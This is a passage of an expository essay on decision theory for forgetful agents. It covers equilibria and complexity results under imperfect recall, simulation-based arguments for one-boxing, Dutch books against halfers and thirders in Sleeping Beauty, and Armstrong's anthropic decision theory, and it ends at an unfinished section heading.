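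With several forgetful players, there may be no set of plans in which each player's plan is best against the others. In Tewolde and colleagues' penalty shoot-out, the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper blocks it, but if she randomises both times, her choices often differ. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) shows that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if each player treats her acts elsewhere as fixed. When players can be absent-minded, some finite games have no evidential equilibrium.

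### How hard it is to find a plan

Finding the driver's best plan takes one line of algebra, but larger problems can be very hard. A policy's expected utility is always a polynomial in the agent's probabilities of acting, such as the driver's 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, one can turn any polynomial into a decision problem for a forgetful agent. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over sets of probabilities.

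This problem is *NP-hard*. A fast method for solving every case of it would also solve many other problems quickly, including hard scheduling problems, for which nobody has found a fast general method. It is NP-hard even if the agent faces only one kind of situation and no history has more than three steps. It is also NP-hard if the agent is not absent-minded but forgets things she once knew. If she forgets nothing, she can find her best plan efficiently.

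The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note that when utilities run from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether some plan reaches a given target or every plan falls short of it by at least 0.1.

Equilibria are easier to find. A policy is an equilibrium for CDT with generalised thirding exactly when it satisfies the *first-order conditions* (also called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions), meaning that no small shift of probability towards another act improves the policy at a rate above zero. Peaks satisfy these conditions, but so do some flat points that aren't peaks. In the longer driver's problem, the polynomial 6p²(1 − p) has zero slope at p = 0, so always turning off passes the causal test.

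An agent can look for such a point by starting anywhere and repeatedly adjusting her policy in whichever direction improves it fastest. Finding one to very high precision is *CLS-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class called continuous local search. These problems always have solutions, which one can search for through small improvements, but the search may take an enormous number of steps. Researchers think these problems are unlikely to be NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove CLS-completeness for cases where one can easily compute a lower bound on how often the agent reaches any situation she reaches at all. These cases include the absent-minded driver and versions of Sleeping Beauty. An efficient method exists for finding such a point to moderate precision.

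Evidential equilibria are probably harder to find than causal ones. Checking a policy against the causal test only requires trying each act on its own, while the evidential test also requires trying every mixture of acts. Tewolde and colleagues found that an efficient method exists at moderate precision if the number of acts available in each situation stays below some fixed limit. Without such a limit, there is probably no efficient method even at that precision.

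An agent who finds an equilibrium still doesn't know how good it is. Deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a given value is NP-hard for both kinds, so looking for the best equilibrium isn't an easy alternative to looking for the best plan.

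## Treating a prediction as a place where one might be

The absent-minded driver can't tell which exit he has reached. An agent facing Newcomb's two boxes may be unsure of her place too, if the predictor forecasts her choice by running a detailed simulation of her. The simulated agent also seems to see two boxes and has the same thoughts about them, so anyone who has those thoughts could be either the real agent or the simulation.

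A causal decision theorist in this position has two possibilities to consider. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If she is the real agent, the boxes are already full or empty, and taking one box costs her $1,000. If she thinks the two equally likely, one-boxing is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing. CDT therefore tells her to take one box. Nothing in this argument runs backwards in time, since a simulated choice comes before the prediction, as the online essay *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* emphasises. Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, gave an early version of the idea.

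The argument resembles functional decision theory, but a functional decision theorist supposes that she settles the prediction and the real choice together. Here the agent affects only one of them and doesn't know which. Against a perfect predictor, a policy of one-boxing earns $999,000 more than a policy of two-boxing, but the agent calculates only half that gain. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, explains that CDT counts the effect of a single decision, while two decisions contribute to the full $999,000.

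The argument also needs the simulated agent to care about the real one, since the simulation will probably end as soon as she has chosen. An agent who cared only about what happened to herself would choose as if she were real and take both boxes, because her choice wouldn't matter to her if she were simulated. Neal finds it bizarre for someone to be indifferent to the real agent when she can never be sure that she isn't that agent.

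### A predictor who only sometimes simulates

Most predictors in the literature are fallible. Cooper and colleagues model one who is right 75% of the time by supposing that she tosses a fair coin. On tails she simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. On heads she fills it at random. A one-boxer then finds the box full with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.25.

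This case has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. The agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot tell the three occasions apart. Thirders give each occasion a credence of 1/3, so their credence in being the simulation is 1/3. Halfers give tails a credence of 1/2 and split it equally between its two occasions, so theirs is 1/4. Either credence is high enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

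The two rules disagree if the predictor rarely simulates. Suppose she does so with probability 0.0015 and otherwise fills the box at random, which makes her right 50.075% of the time. One-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 0.0015, worth $1,500, and costs $1,000, so it is the better policy by $500.

| | Simulates with probability 0.5 | Simulates with probability 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one-boxing, as a policy | $499,000 | $500 |
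| Thirder's credence in being simulated | 33.3% | 0.150% |
| Gain from one-boxing, by CDT with thirding | $332,667 | $499 |
| Halfer's credence in being simulated | 25% | 0.075% |
| Gain from one-boxing, by CDT with halfing | $249,250 | −$249 |

A causal decision theorist who is a thirder takes one box in both cases. In this model her figure is always the gain from the policy divided by the expected number of choices, here 1.0015, so the two have the same sign. If she is a halfer, she takes both boxes in the second case. She counts a simulated choice at only half its weight, so she one-boxes only if the predictor simulates with a probability of about 0.002 or more, when 0.001 would be enough to make one-boxing the better policy. (A halfer who follows EDT has no such trouble.)

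The causal halfer's choice also depends on details that ought not to matter. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation, then acts on its result with probability 0.50075 and does the opposite otherwise. The predictor is exactly as accurate as before, but the halfer is now 50% confident of being the simulation. The halfer therefore expects to gain $250 by taking one box, and does so. Thirders take one box whichever way the predictor works.

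### Dependence functions

Suppose an agent takes some option with probability p. Another part of the world, which Cooper and colleagues call a *dependant*, takes the corresponding option with probability F(p), where F is its *dependence function*. An exact copy who randomises independently has F(p) = p. The 75% predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Cooper and colleagues ask when one can replace a dependant with simulations of the agent so that CDT with generalised thirding supports the ex ante optimal policy, as it did for the driver.

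An exact replacement has to work by sampling. The dependant draws a fixed number of independent acts from the agent's policy and applies a fixed rule to them, which may itself involve chance. For example, a predictor might run three simulations and follow the majority. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Neal calculates that the best policy against her is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which has an expected payoff eight cents higher than always one-boxing. An agent who occasionally takes both boxes will usually do so when the simulations don't, so the agent sometimes gets the extra $1,000 with very little risk of losing the million.

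Any rule of this kind makes F a polynomial in p, but simulations can't reproduce every polynomial. For example, F(p) = 4p(1 − p) is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1/2. Since F(0) = 0, the dependant must never take the option after a run of samples in which the agent never took it. But an agent with p = 1/2 will sometimes produce such a run, so the dependant can't be certain to take the option at p = 1/2, as F(1/2) = 1 requires. When there are two options, simulations can exactly reproduce any polynomial that stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The only other functions they can reproduce are the constants 0 and 1.

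### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Dorothea chooses once and Theodora chooses twice, with a drug that makes Theodora forget her first choice. Theodora counts as having defected if she defects at least once. Dorothea cares only about her own payoff, which is 2 if she defects, plus 3 if Theodora cooperates both times.

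The twins reason alike, but Theodora is less decisive. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora cooperates only five times out of six. The value of Dorothea's policy is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which peaks at about 2.19 when p ≈ 0.88. Always cooperating and always defecting are each worth about 2.08.

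Simulations can reproduce this function exactly. On each awakening, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6 she then does what the majority of them did, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. Over two awakenings there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by generalised thirding Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

Suppose she expects to cooperate with probability 0.88 wherever she is.

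- If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. Weighted by 1/7, this is a loss of 0.29.
- If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations in her group disagree, which has probability 0.21. It then changes the chance that Theodora cooperates on that occasion by 2/3. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability 0.81, and it is then worth 3. The product is about 0.33, and weighting it by 6/7 gives a gain of 0.29.

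The gain and the loss cancel, so she has no reason to depart from the best policy. But she has no reason to depart from always defecting either, because one simulated act can't change a majority when the other two simulations defect. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is also stable, although its value of 1.68 is the lowest of any policy. As in the games with imperfect recall, CDT with thirding allows the best policy but also allows worse ones.

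### When no number of simulations is enough

In another version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1 on the medication. The probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions is the same, so her probability of cooperating on each is F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate whenever the medication leaves her free to choose, which is worth 2.9.

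A square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces this function exactly. Theodora could approximate it by running N simulations on each awakening, finding the fraction that cooperated, and applying F to that fraction. As N grows, the approximation approaches F everywhere, and the method works for any continuous dependence function. The best policies for the approximate problems also approach the best policies for the original one. In this example, always cooperating is the only stable policy once N is large enough.

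The drawback is that Dorothea's beliefs become very strange. There are 2N simulations inside Theodora, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/(2N + 1). The better the model, the more confident she is that she is one of Theodora's simulations.

Cooper and colleagues avoid the limit with a rule they call *generalised generalised thirding*, which does not use simulations. Because CDT holds fixed what happens elsewhere, the agent needs to know only how each dependant responds to a small change in her policy. The rule gives each dependant a weight and a *transformation function*, which specifies what the dependant would do if the agent were in its place and took a given act. Together, the weight and the function must match the slope of F at the agent's current policy. Her credence in being a dependant is then proportional to its weight multiplied by the number of times she expects it to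 act.

For the medicated twins, one permissible choice of weights is 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's two acts. Dorothea's credence that she is herself is then 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 4) = 1/6. If she is herself, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is in Theodora's place, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Her expected gain from cooperating is (5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

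This works whenever the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning they have no jumps or kinks. The stable policies are then those that satisfy the first-order conditions, as in games with imperfect recall, so they always include the best policy.

The resulting credences are hard to read as beliefs about where one is. Other permissible weights would give Dorothea a credence other than 1/6 without changing which policies are stable. The 1/7 could also change without affecting which policies are stable. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation on each awakening and ignored it, Dorothea's credence would fall to 1/9. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. They have shown that such beliefs exist, but not that an agent should have them for some independent reason.

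### Jumps and shared coins

The method can fail if F jumps. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and the left one pays $1 more. A predictor who can read her exact probabilities also gives her $1,000,000 if she presses left with probability exactly 1/2. She should obviously randomise evenly, but a causal decision theorist will do that only if the two buttons seem equally good. Something therefore has to offset the extra dollar, such as a small chance that she is the predictor and would lose the million by pressing left. But her beliefs about where she is shouldn't depend on the prizes, and beliefs that exactly offset a $1 bonus won't offset a $2 bonus.

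Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result about theories of self-location. They require that such a theory give the agent some credence in being any exact copy of her that may exist, and no credence in situations that have no chance of arising. She must also expect that, if she is the copy, her act will be the copy's act or at least make it more likely. They then describe a problem with a discontinuous dependence function in which no theory that meets these requirements makes the best policy stable under CDT.

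The results also assume that the agent and her dependants randomise independently. To show why, Cooper and colleagues adapt an offer that *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses to argue that CDT voluntarily loses money. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulated agent didn't take. If the simulated agent took neither, the predictor chose a box at random.

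If the real and simulated agents can toss separate coins, the best policy is to buy a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average. If their coins always land the same way, an agent who buys a box always gets the empty one, so the best policy is to buy neither. But if she expects to buy neither, she will think that each box has an even chance of holding $3, and that buying one is worth 50 cents to her if she is real. If she is the simulation, she is indifferent, because she expects the real agent to buy nothing. Any credence in being real therefore makes her want to buy a box.

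### Is there anyone there to be?

All of this assumes that an agent could be a prediction. Neal thinks this is true only of some predictions. He thinks a near-perfect prediction of a human being would require simulating her thoughts, because her choice might depend on which memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious, and she couldn't rule out being the simulation.

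Neal contrasts this with a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might rely on church membership, library loans or bowling scores. Using these records doesn't create another person who is wondering about the boxes, so the agent knows that she is real. Neal says that she should take both boxes, although a policy of one-boxing is better by $599,000 on average. He would give the same advice if the predictor used a detailed simulation that wasn't conscious.

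Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even if nobody simulated her. They argue that if something is certain to act as she does, she might treat it as an exact copy, because whether she identifies with it should depend only on how it behaves or functions. Under their rule, she would take one box in Neal's town, provided she regards her own policy as evidence about the prediction.

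Treating a prediction as a place where one might be demands a lot of an agent's beliefs. Cooper and colleagues point out that if twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is, and CDT may then fail to support the best policy. To restore that support, they let an agent give credence to being in places where she would see something other than what she actually sees. A twin who sees that her shoes are red must then give some credence to being the twin in blue shoes.

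Their definition of a dependant also does not specify how the dependence must arise. If an agent's policy is evidence about whether she carries the gene in the medical case, the gene is a dependant too. The rule then requires her to give some credence to being her own gene, and she gives up tea to stop herself from carrying it. A defender could restrict the rule to dependants that run something like the agent's own procedure. This would exclude the gene, but also the bowling scores, and the defender would have to answer MacAskill's question about what counts as running the same procedure.

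## Betting arguments about Sleeping Beauty

If halfers or thirders made obviously bad bets because of their beliefs, that would be a reason to think those beliefs mistaken. The usual argument uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one but that together are certain to lose her money. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't. She will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains and another $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it doesn't, so she loses $2 whatever the weather. This certain loss reveals an inconsistency in her beliefs.

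The Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty are *diachronic*, meaning that the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, also requires that the agent be willing to accept the bets even when she knows exactly how the bookmaker will offer them. Otherwise she might lose only because she lacked information, as anyone could when betting on tomorrow's weather against a bookmaker who already knows it.

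A Dutch book that Joseph Halpern proposed against thirders fails this condition. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she takes one that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, which is fair for someone who thinks tails twice as likely as heads. She loses $5 however the coin lands. But if she knows that the bookmaker makes the second offer only on Mondays, she can infer from it that today is Monday. Her credence in heads then returns to 1/2, and she refuses the bet. If he makes the offer at every awakening, she wins $10 twice on tails, for a net gain of $5.

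### Hitchcock's bets

Christopher Hitchcock designed a Dutch book against halfers in which the bookmaker never knows more than Beauty, because he sleeps and wakes whenever she does and takes the same drug. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) sets out the stakes. On Sunday, the bookmaker charges $15 for a ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time they wake up, he charges $10 for a ticket that pays $20 if the coin landed heads.

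| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's ticket | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's ticket | none | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

If Beauty's credence is 1/2, she considers every ticket fairly priced, so the bookmaker can get her to prefer buying by adding a few cents to each prize. A thirder buys on Sunday but not when she wakes up, because she then expects to lose $3.33 on each ticket.

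Frank Arntzenius had already noticed that a halfer can escape too, because her bets need not match her credence. If she follows EDT, buying means winning $10 on heads but losing $20 on tails, since she would then buy at both awakenings. With credence 1/2 in heads, she expects to lose $5 by buying, so she refuses.

A halfer who follows CDT ignores any loss at the other awakening, because it is the same whether or not she buys a ticket now. She then weighs a gain of $10 against an equally likely loss of $10, so a few extra cents are enough to make her buy.

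### Counting the second awakening twice

Briggs devised another book against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening, she can take a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. If she accepts every time, she loses $5 whether the coin lands heads (15 − 20) or tails (−15 + 5 + 5).

When an evidential thirder wakes up, she gives tails a credence of 2/3 because tails leads to two awakenings. She also expects to win $10 on tails instead of $5, again because tails leads to two awakenings. The bet is therefore worth

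1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0,

and a few cents will persuade her to accept it. On Sunday, she would have valued a plan of always accepting it at 1/2 × (−$20) + 1/2 × $10 = −$5. She has counted the second awakening once in her credence and once more in the payoff.

The table compares how the possible positions value the bets that Beauty can take when she wakes up, leaving out the few extra cents.

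| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| As a plan, judged on Sunday | −$5 | −$5 |
| Halfer, EDT | −$5 | −$5 |
| Thirder, CDT | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| Halfer, CDT | $0 | −$7.50 |
| Thirder, EDT | −$10 | $0 |

Briggs proves that evidential halfers and causal thirders are immune to all such books, provided that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Suppose a history h has N awakenings and a bet pays X at each of them. A plan of always accepting the bet is worth the sum of P(h) × N × X over all histories. An evidential halfer calculates this sum, because she multiplies the payoff by N. A causal thirder multiplies the probability by N instead, then rescales her probabilities to add up to one, which doesn't affect whether the total is positive. Both therefore accept a bet only if always accepting it has a positive expected value on Sunday, and bets that each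 meet this condition can't add up to a certain loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to the causal halfer, who leaves N out, or the evidential thirder, who includes it twice.

Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers, and gets the same result by scoring beliefs for accuracy. The absent-minded driver's best plan was also stable under these pairings.

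Double counting can lead to large errors. The online essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) discusses an example from Paul Christiano, in which a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. The statement had seemed 50% likely. Suppose that a hundred copies of the agent each have such a calculator, and that she cares equally about all their winnings. About 99 copies see this report if the statement is true, and about one does if it is false. A thirder who sees it becomes 99% confident that the statement is true. If she also follows EDT, she weighs 99 winning bets if it is true against one losing bet if it is false, so she will risk up to $9,801 to win $1, whereas a good plan would let her risk at most $99.

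### Rooms of different colours

Conitzer found a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. In it, Beauty gets different information at different awakenings, which Briggs's proof doesn't allow for.

Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The four possible histories are equally likely. On Sunday, the bookmaker charges $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he charges $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

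| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday's ticket | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday's ticket | none | +$9 | +$9 | none |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out "black, then grey", and each of the other three histories contains exactly one awakening in a white room. Halfers and thirders should therefore agree that each has a probability of 1/3, so she is two-thirds confident that Tuesday's room is not grey. If she follows CDT, the ticket is worth 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2 to her, and she refuses it.

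If she follows EDT, she reasons that she would have no reason to choose differently in a black room, so if she buys here she also buys there. The ticket is now worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. She buys it, does the same in the black room, and loses $2 overall. Always buying these tickets loses $3 on average.

Conitzer attributes the mistake to a biased selection of histories. When Beauty is in a white room, she counts the gain from the ticket she would buy in a black room, but only in histories that contain both colours, where that ticket wins. She leaves out the $24 that buying in a black room loses in the history "black, then grey", because seeing a white room has ruled that history out.

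The argument assumes that her act is evidence about what she does in situations that are symmetrical with her own but distinguishable from it. Tewolde and colleagues reject this assumption in their version of EDT. Their version coincides with CDT whenever no situation occurs twice in one history, so neither an agent who follows it nor a CDT agent would buy the ticket.

Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable for Beauty to reject the assumption that she would choose the same way whatever the colour of the room. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. A neurological examination might even have shown Beauty that the colour of a room has no influence on her decisions. The Dutch book also works if she is only 99% confident in the assumption.

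The argument also works without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones, and if they follow EDT, they lose money on the same bets. An agent who first chose one rule for all the rooms, as UDT1.1 requires, would refuse the bets because buying them loses $3 on average.

Conitzer regards the Dutch book as a serious problem for EDT, though he notes that it doesn't seem to apply where an act is evidence about a gene or a predictor. The Dutch book doesn't favour thirders over halfers, because both have the same beliefs in these rooms.

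### The halfer rule

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues against generalised double halving without using bets. He and Briggs call this form of halfing the halfer rule.

Beauty again wakes on both days. On Sunday, the experimenters toss two fair coins that look alike. They show her one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Suppose she wakes up and sees heads. Her credence that the two coins landed the same way should surely be 1/2, since seeing today's coin gives her no evidence about whether the other one matches it. But the halfer rule makes it 1/3. The rule discards only the history in which both coins landed tails and gives the other three 1/3 each, and the coins match in only one of them.

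It would also be 1/3 if she saw tails. She therefore knows on Sunday that her credence will be 1/3 on both days, but her credence on Sunday is 1/2. This violates the *Reflection Principle*, which requires an agent who knows her later credence to have it already. Halfers often accuse thirders of violating the same principle. If someone then tells Beauty what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2 whichever day it is, although she has neither slept nor forgotten anything in between. Thirders answer 1/2 throughout, because two of the four awakenings at which she might see heads are in the history where both coins landed heads.

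Briggs raises a related problem using Michael Titelbaum's *Technicolor Beauty*. In this version, a friend rolls a die to choose which day to show Beauty red paper and which day to show her blue, and shows her the paper only if she is awake. Seeing either color rules out one of the two heads histories and neither of the tails histories, so the rule lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. A halfer who uses the rule therefore gives the thirder's answer whenever some irrelevant detail distinguishes Beauty's awakenings, and real awakenings would almost always differ in some detail.

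Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, replies that seeing red and seeing blue are not mutually exclusive, because after tails she sees both. On Sunday, each has a probability of 3/4, so a credence in heads of 1/3 given either one is consistent with 1/2 overall. This is correct, and one could say the same about the two coins. But Beauty still ends up with a credence of 1/3 once she looks at the paper, whichever colour it is, and critics find this hard to accept.

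Halfers can avoid the result for the two coins by using SSA and treating the present awakening as a random draw from those in the actual history. Seeing heads is then certain if both coins landed heads and has probability 1/2 if only one did, so Beauty's credence that the coins match is 1/2. However, if the experimenters let her sleep through any day whose coin landed tails, this credence falls to 1/3. So what she should believe when she sees heads depends on whether they would have woken her for tails.

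Kai Draper and Joel Pust discovered that halfers who use SSA also face a Dutch book in the original experiment. Suppose Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. On Monday, after learning what day it is, she is two-thirds confident of heads and takes a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Each bet is fair by her beliefs at the time, but together they lose her $5 however the coin lands. EDT doesn't help her, because once she knows the day she makes only one such bet.

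### Is it irrational to lose?

Some halfers accept the loss. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz 2008) compares Hitchcock's Dutch book with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In Schwarz's version, the ticket at each awakening costs $40 and pays $100 on heads. A halfer's expected results are as follows.

| | Would buy at the other awakening | Wouldn't buy at the other awakening |
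|---|---|---|
| Buys now | −$10 | $10 |
| Doesn't buy now | −$20 | $0 |

Buying is better by $10 in either column, yet someone who always buys does worse on average than someone who never does. An additional bet on Sunday turns the buyer's expected loss into a certain loss of $5. Schwarz thinks CDT is right about twins, so he concludes that a causal halfer should buy the tickets and accept the $5 loss. She can never choose what she does at both awakenings. Ending up poorer than an evidential decision theorist doesn't prove her irrational here any more than it does in Newcomb's problem.

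One reader objected that twins may have different interests, whereas Beauty is playing against herself and should cooperate. Schwarz answered that only the payoffs matter, and that each player controls only her own act even if both want the same thing.

This is a consistent position for a causal decision theorist. But a causal thirder, who also controls only her present act, avoids the loss. She values the ticket at 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $40 = −$6.67, so she declines it. A causal decision theorist who wants her separate choices to add up to a good plan therefore does better as a thirder, even if being a halfer isn't irrational.

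Zhang defends halfing in the opposite way, by rejecting CDT for this problem. If it is Monday, Beauty hasn't yet made Tuesday's choice, so that choice isn't already settled, unlike the contents of Newcomb's box. With a hundred awakenings after tails, Zhang adds, a causal halfer would lose far more, while an evidential halfer would still refuse the bet. Zhang concludes that EDT suits the problem better and that 1/2 is therefore the correct credence.

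These arguments are not convincing. The drug prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's, so CDT holds Tuesday's choice fixed even though it comes later. A causal thirder would also refuse the bet, however many awakenings there were. Zhang doesn't answer Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential decision theorists either.

### Beliefs that don't match the best plan

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends thirders who follow evidential decision theory, the agents who are vulnerable to Briggs's Dutch book. If such an agent can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the waking bets, and the bookmaker will gain nothing. If she wakes up without having committed herself, she thinks that tails is twice as likely as heads and that, if the coin landed tails, betting on it now means she wins the bet at both awakenings. The paper argues that she has no reason to ignore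 either consideration, or to judge the bet by Sunday's probabilities after Sunday has passed. It concedes that this won't persuade anyone who takes it as basic that choices should be best according to the prior.

According to the essay, choosing beliefs to suit a decision theory would also be strange. Someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is right would have to adjust her confidence in heads each time she changed her mind about Newcomb's problem, even though she had learned nothing about the coin.

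Evidential decision theorists who are halfers can still accept bets that lose money on average. In the essay's example, ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Each person in a red jacket is offered a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, anyone who plans to accept it has a 5% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, so she loses 25 cents on average. An evidential halfer who finds herself in a red jacket still gives heads a credence of 1/2, because somebody was bound to get one. If she doubts that the others will choose as she does, or doesn't care what happens to them, she values the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2 and accepts it. Her calculation undercounts the people who lose on tails. The evidential thirder in Briggs's Dutch book makes a different mistake,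 which is to overcount the awakenings that win on tails.

The essay is right that losing bets don't by themselves refute a belief. An agent's bets depend on her credence multiplied by the payoff she thinks goes with her choice, so doubling either has the same effect. Betting can therefore test a belief and a decision theory together against the best plan, but it can't test the belief alone.

Even the halfer rule's implausible answer about the two coins can lead to sensible bets. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can take a bet that wins $10 if the coins match and loses $10 if they don't. She sees heads, follows EDT, and assumes only that she would do the same whenever she sees heads. She takes the bet twice if both coins landed heads, so she values betting at 1/3 × $20 − 2/3 × $10 = $0. This is the right value for a bet on whether two fair coins match, although she thinks the probability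 of a match is only 1/3.

One could try to isolate the belief by considering only certain kinds of decision. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) supports thirding for a class it calls additive games, but acknowledges that some other natural class might favour halfing. A thirder would then need a reason to prefer additive games that didn't already assume thirding. Conitzer's two-coin example puts more pressure on halfers than any of the Dutch books do, because the halfer's belief itself seems wrong there, before anyone has offered a bet.

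## How concern for one's copies sets the odds

In the usual Sleeping Beauty bets, she keeps anything she wins on Monday and Tuesday and cares about the total. But someone who wakes up in the incubator, where a coin toss determines whether there are one or two people, may not care what the person in the other room wins. Armstrong argues that the right bet depends on how much the copies care about one another. He thinks that once we know this, we can work out the bet without deciding whether Beauty should be a halfer or a thirder.

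Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* (ADT) uses only facts that halfers and thirders both accept. These are the probabilities an outsider would give to each world, the agent's utilities, and the links between decisions, such as identical copies choosing alike. In *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, Armstrong describes the theory as part of updateless decision theory that needs fewer and more natural assumptions.

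### A coupon at every awakening

Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes up, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she be willing to pay for it? (The seller is a machine so that an altruistic Beauty doesn't have to worry about the seller's losses.) Armstrong considers several versions of Beauty:

- A *non-indexical* Beauty is devoted to an impersonal cause, such as making paperclips, and doesn't care who earns the money for it.
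- A *total utilitarian* adds up everyone's welfare, including her own.
- An *average utilitarian* divides that total by the number of people. She counts Monday's and Tuesday's Beauty as two people, since neither remembers the other.
- A *selfish* Beauty doesn't care about her other copy at all.

Identical copies can want different things if their preferences contain words like "my". Two nationalists may each put "my country" first and end up on opposite sides of a war. Similarly, two selfish copies each want any money to go to "me", which refers to a different copy in each case.

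### Plans made on Sunday

Armstrong's principle of *anthropic diachronic consistency* is that an agent can commit herself to a later decision unless her later self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can therefore commit both of her later selves to a price, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, because the drug will make her forget the commitment.

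A non-indexical Beauty knows on Sunday that she will buy one coupon after heads and two after tails. If each costs £x, her cause loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails. The plan to buy is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

which is positive if x is below 2/3. She therefore commits herself to paying anything up to £2/3, or about 67p. A total utilitarian pays the same price, because she also adds up the gains on tails. She doesn't need to be altruistic towards everyone, as long as she cares about her copies as much as herself.

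An average utilitarian values a gain of 1 − x for each of two people no more than the same gain for one person. The plan is worth 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x to her, so she pays at most 50p.

The total utilitarian's price equals a thirder's credence in tails, and the average utilitarian's price equals a halfer's. Yet both calculations give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each.

Averaging also makes sense of a halfer's most awkward answer, which is to be two-thirds confident of heads on learning that it is Monday. Suppose that on Monday the machine tells Beauty what day it is and offers her, for £y, a coupon that pays £1 on heads. After tails, only one of the two people loses y, so the average falls by y/2. The plan to buy is worth 1/2 × (1 − y) − 1/2 × y/2 = 1/2 − 0.75y, so an average utilitarian pays up to 67p, while a total utilitarian pays up to 50p. The average utilitarian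 pays more because a loss after tails matters half as much to her as a loss after heads, so her price doesn't mean she expects a fair coin to land heads.

### When there was no Sunday

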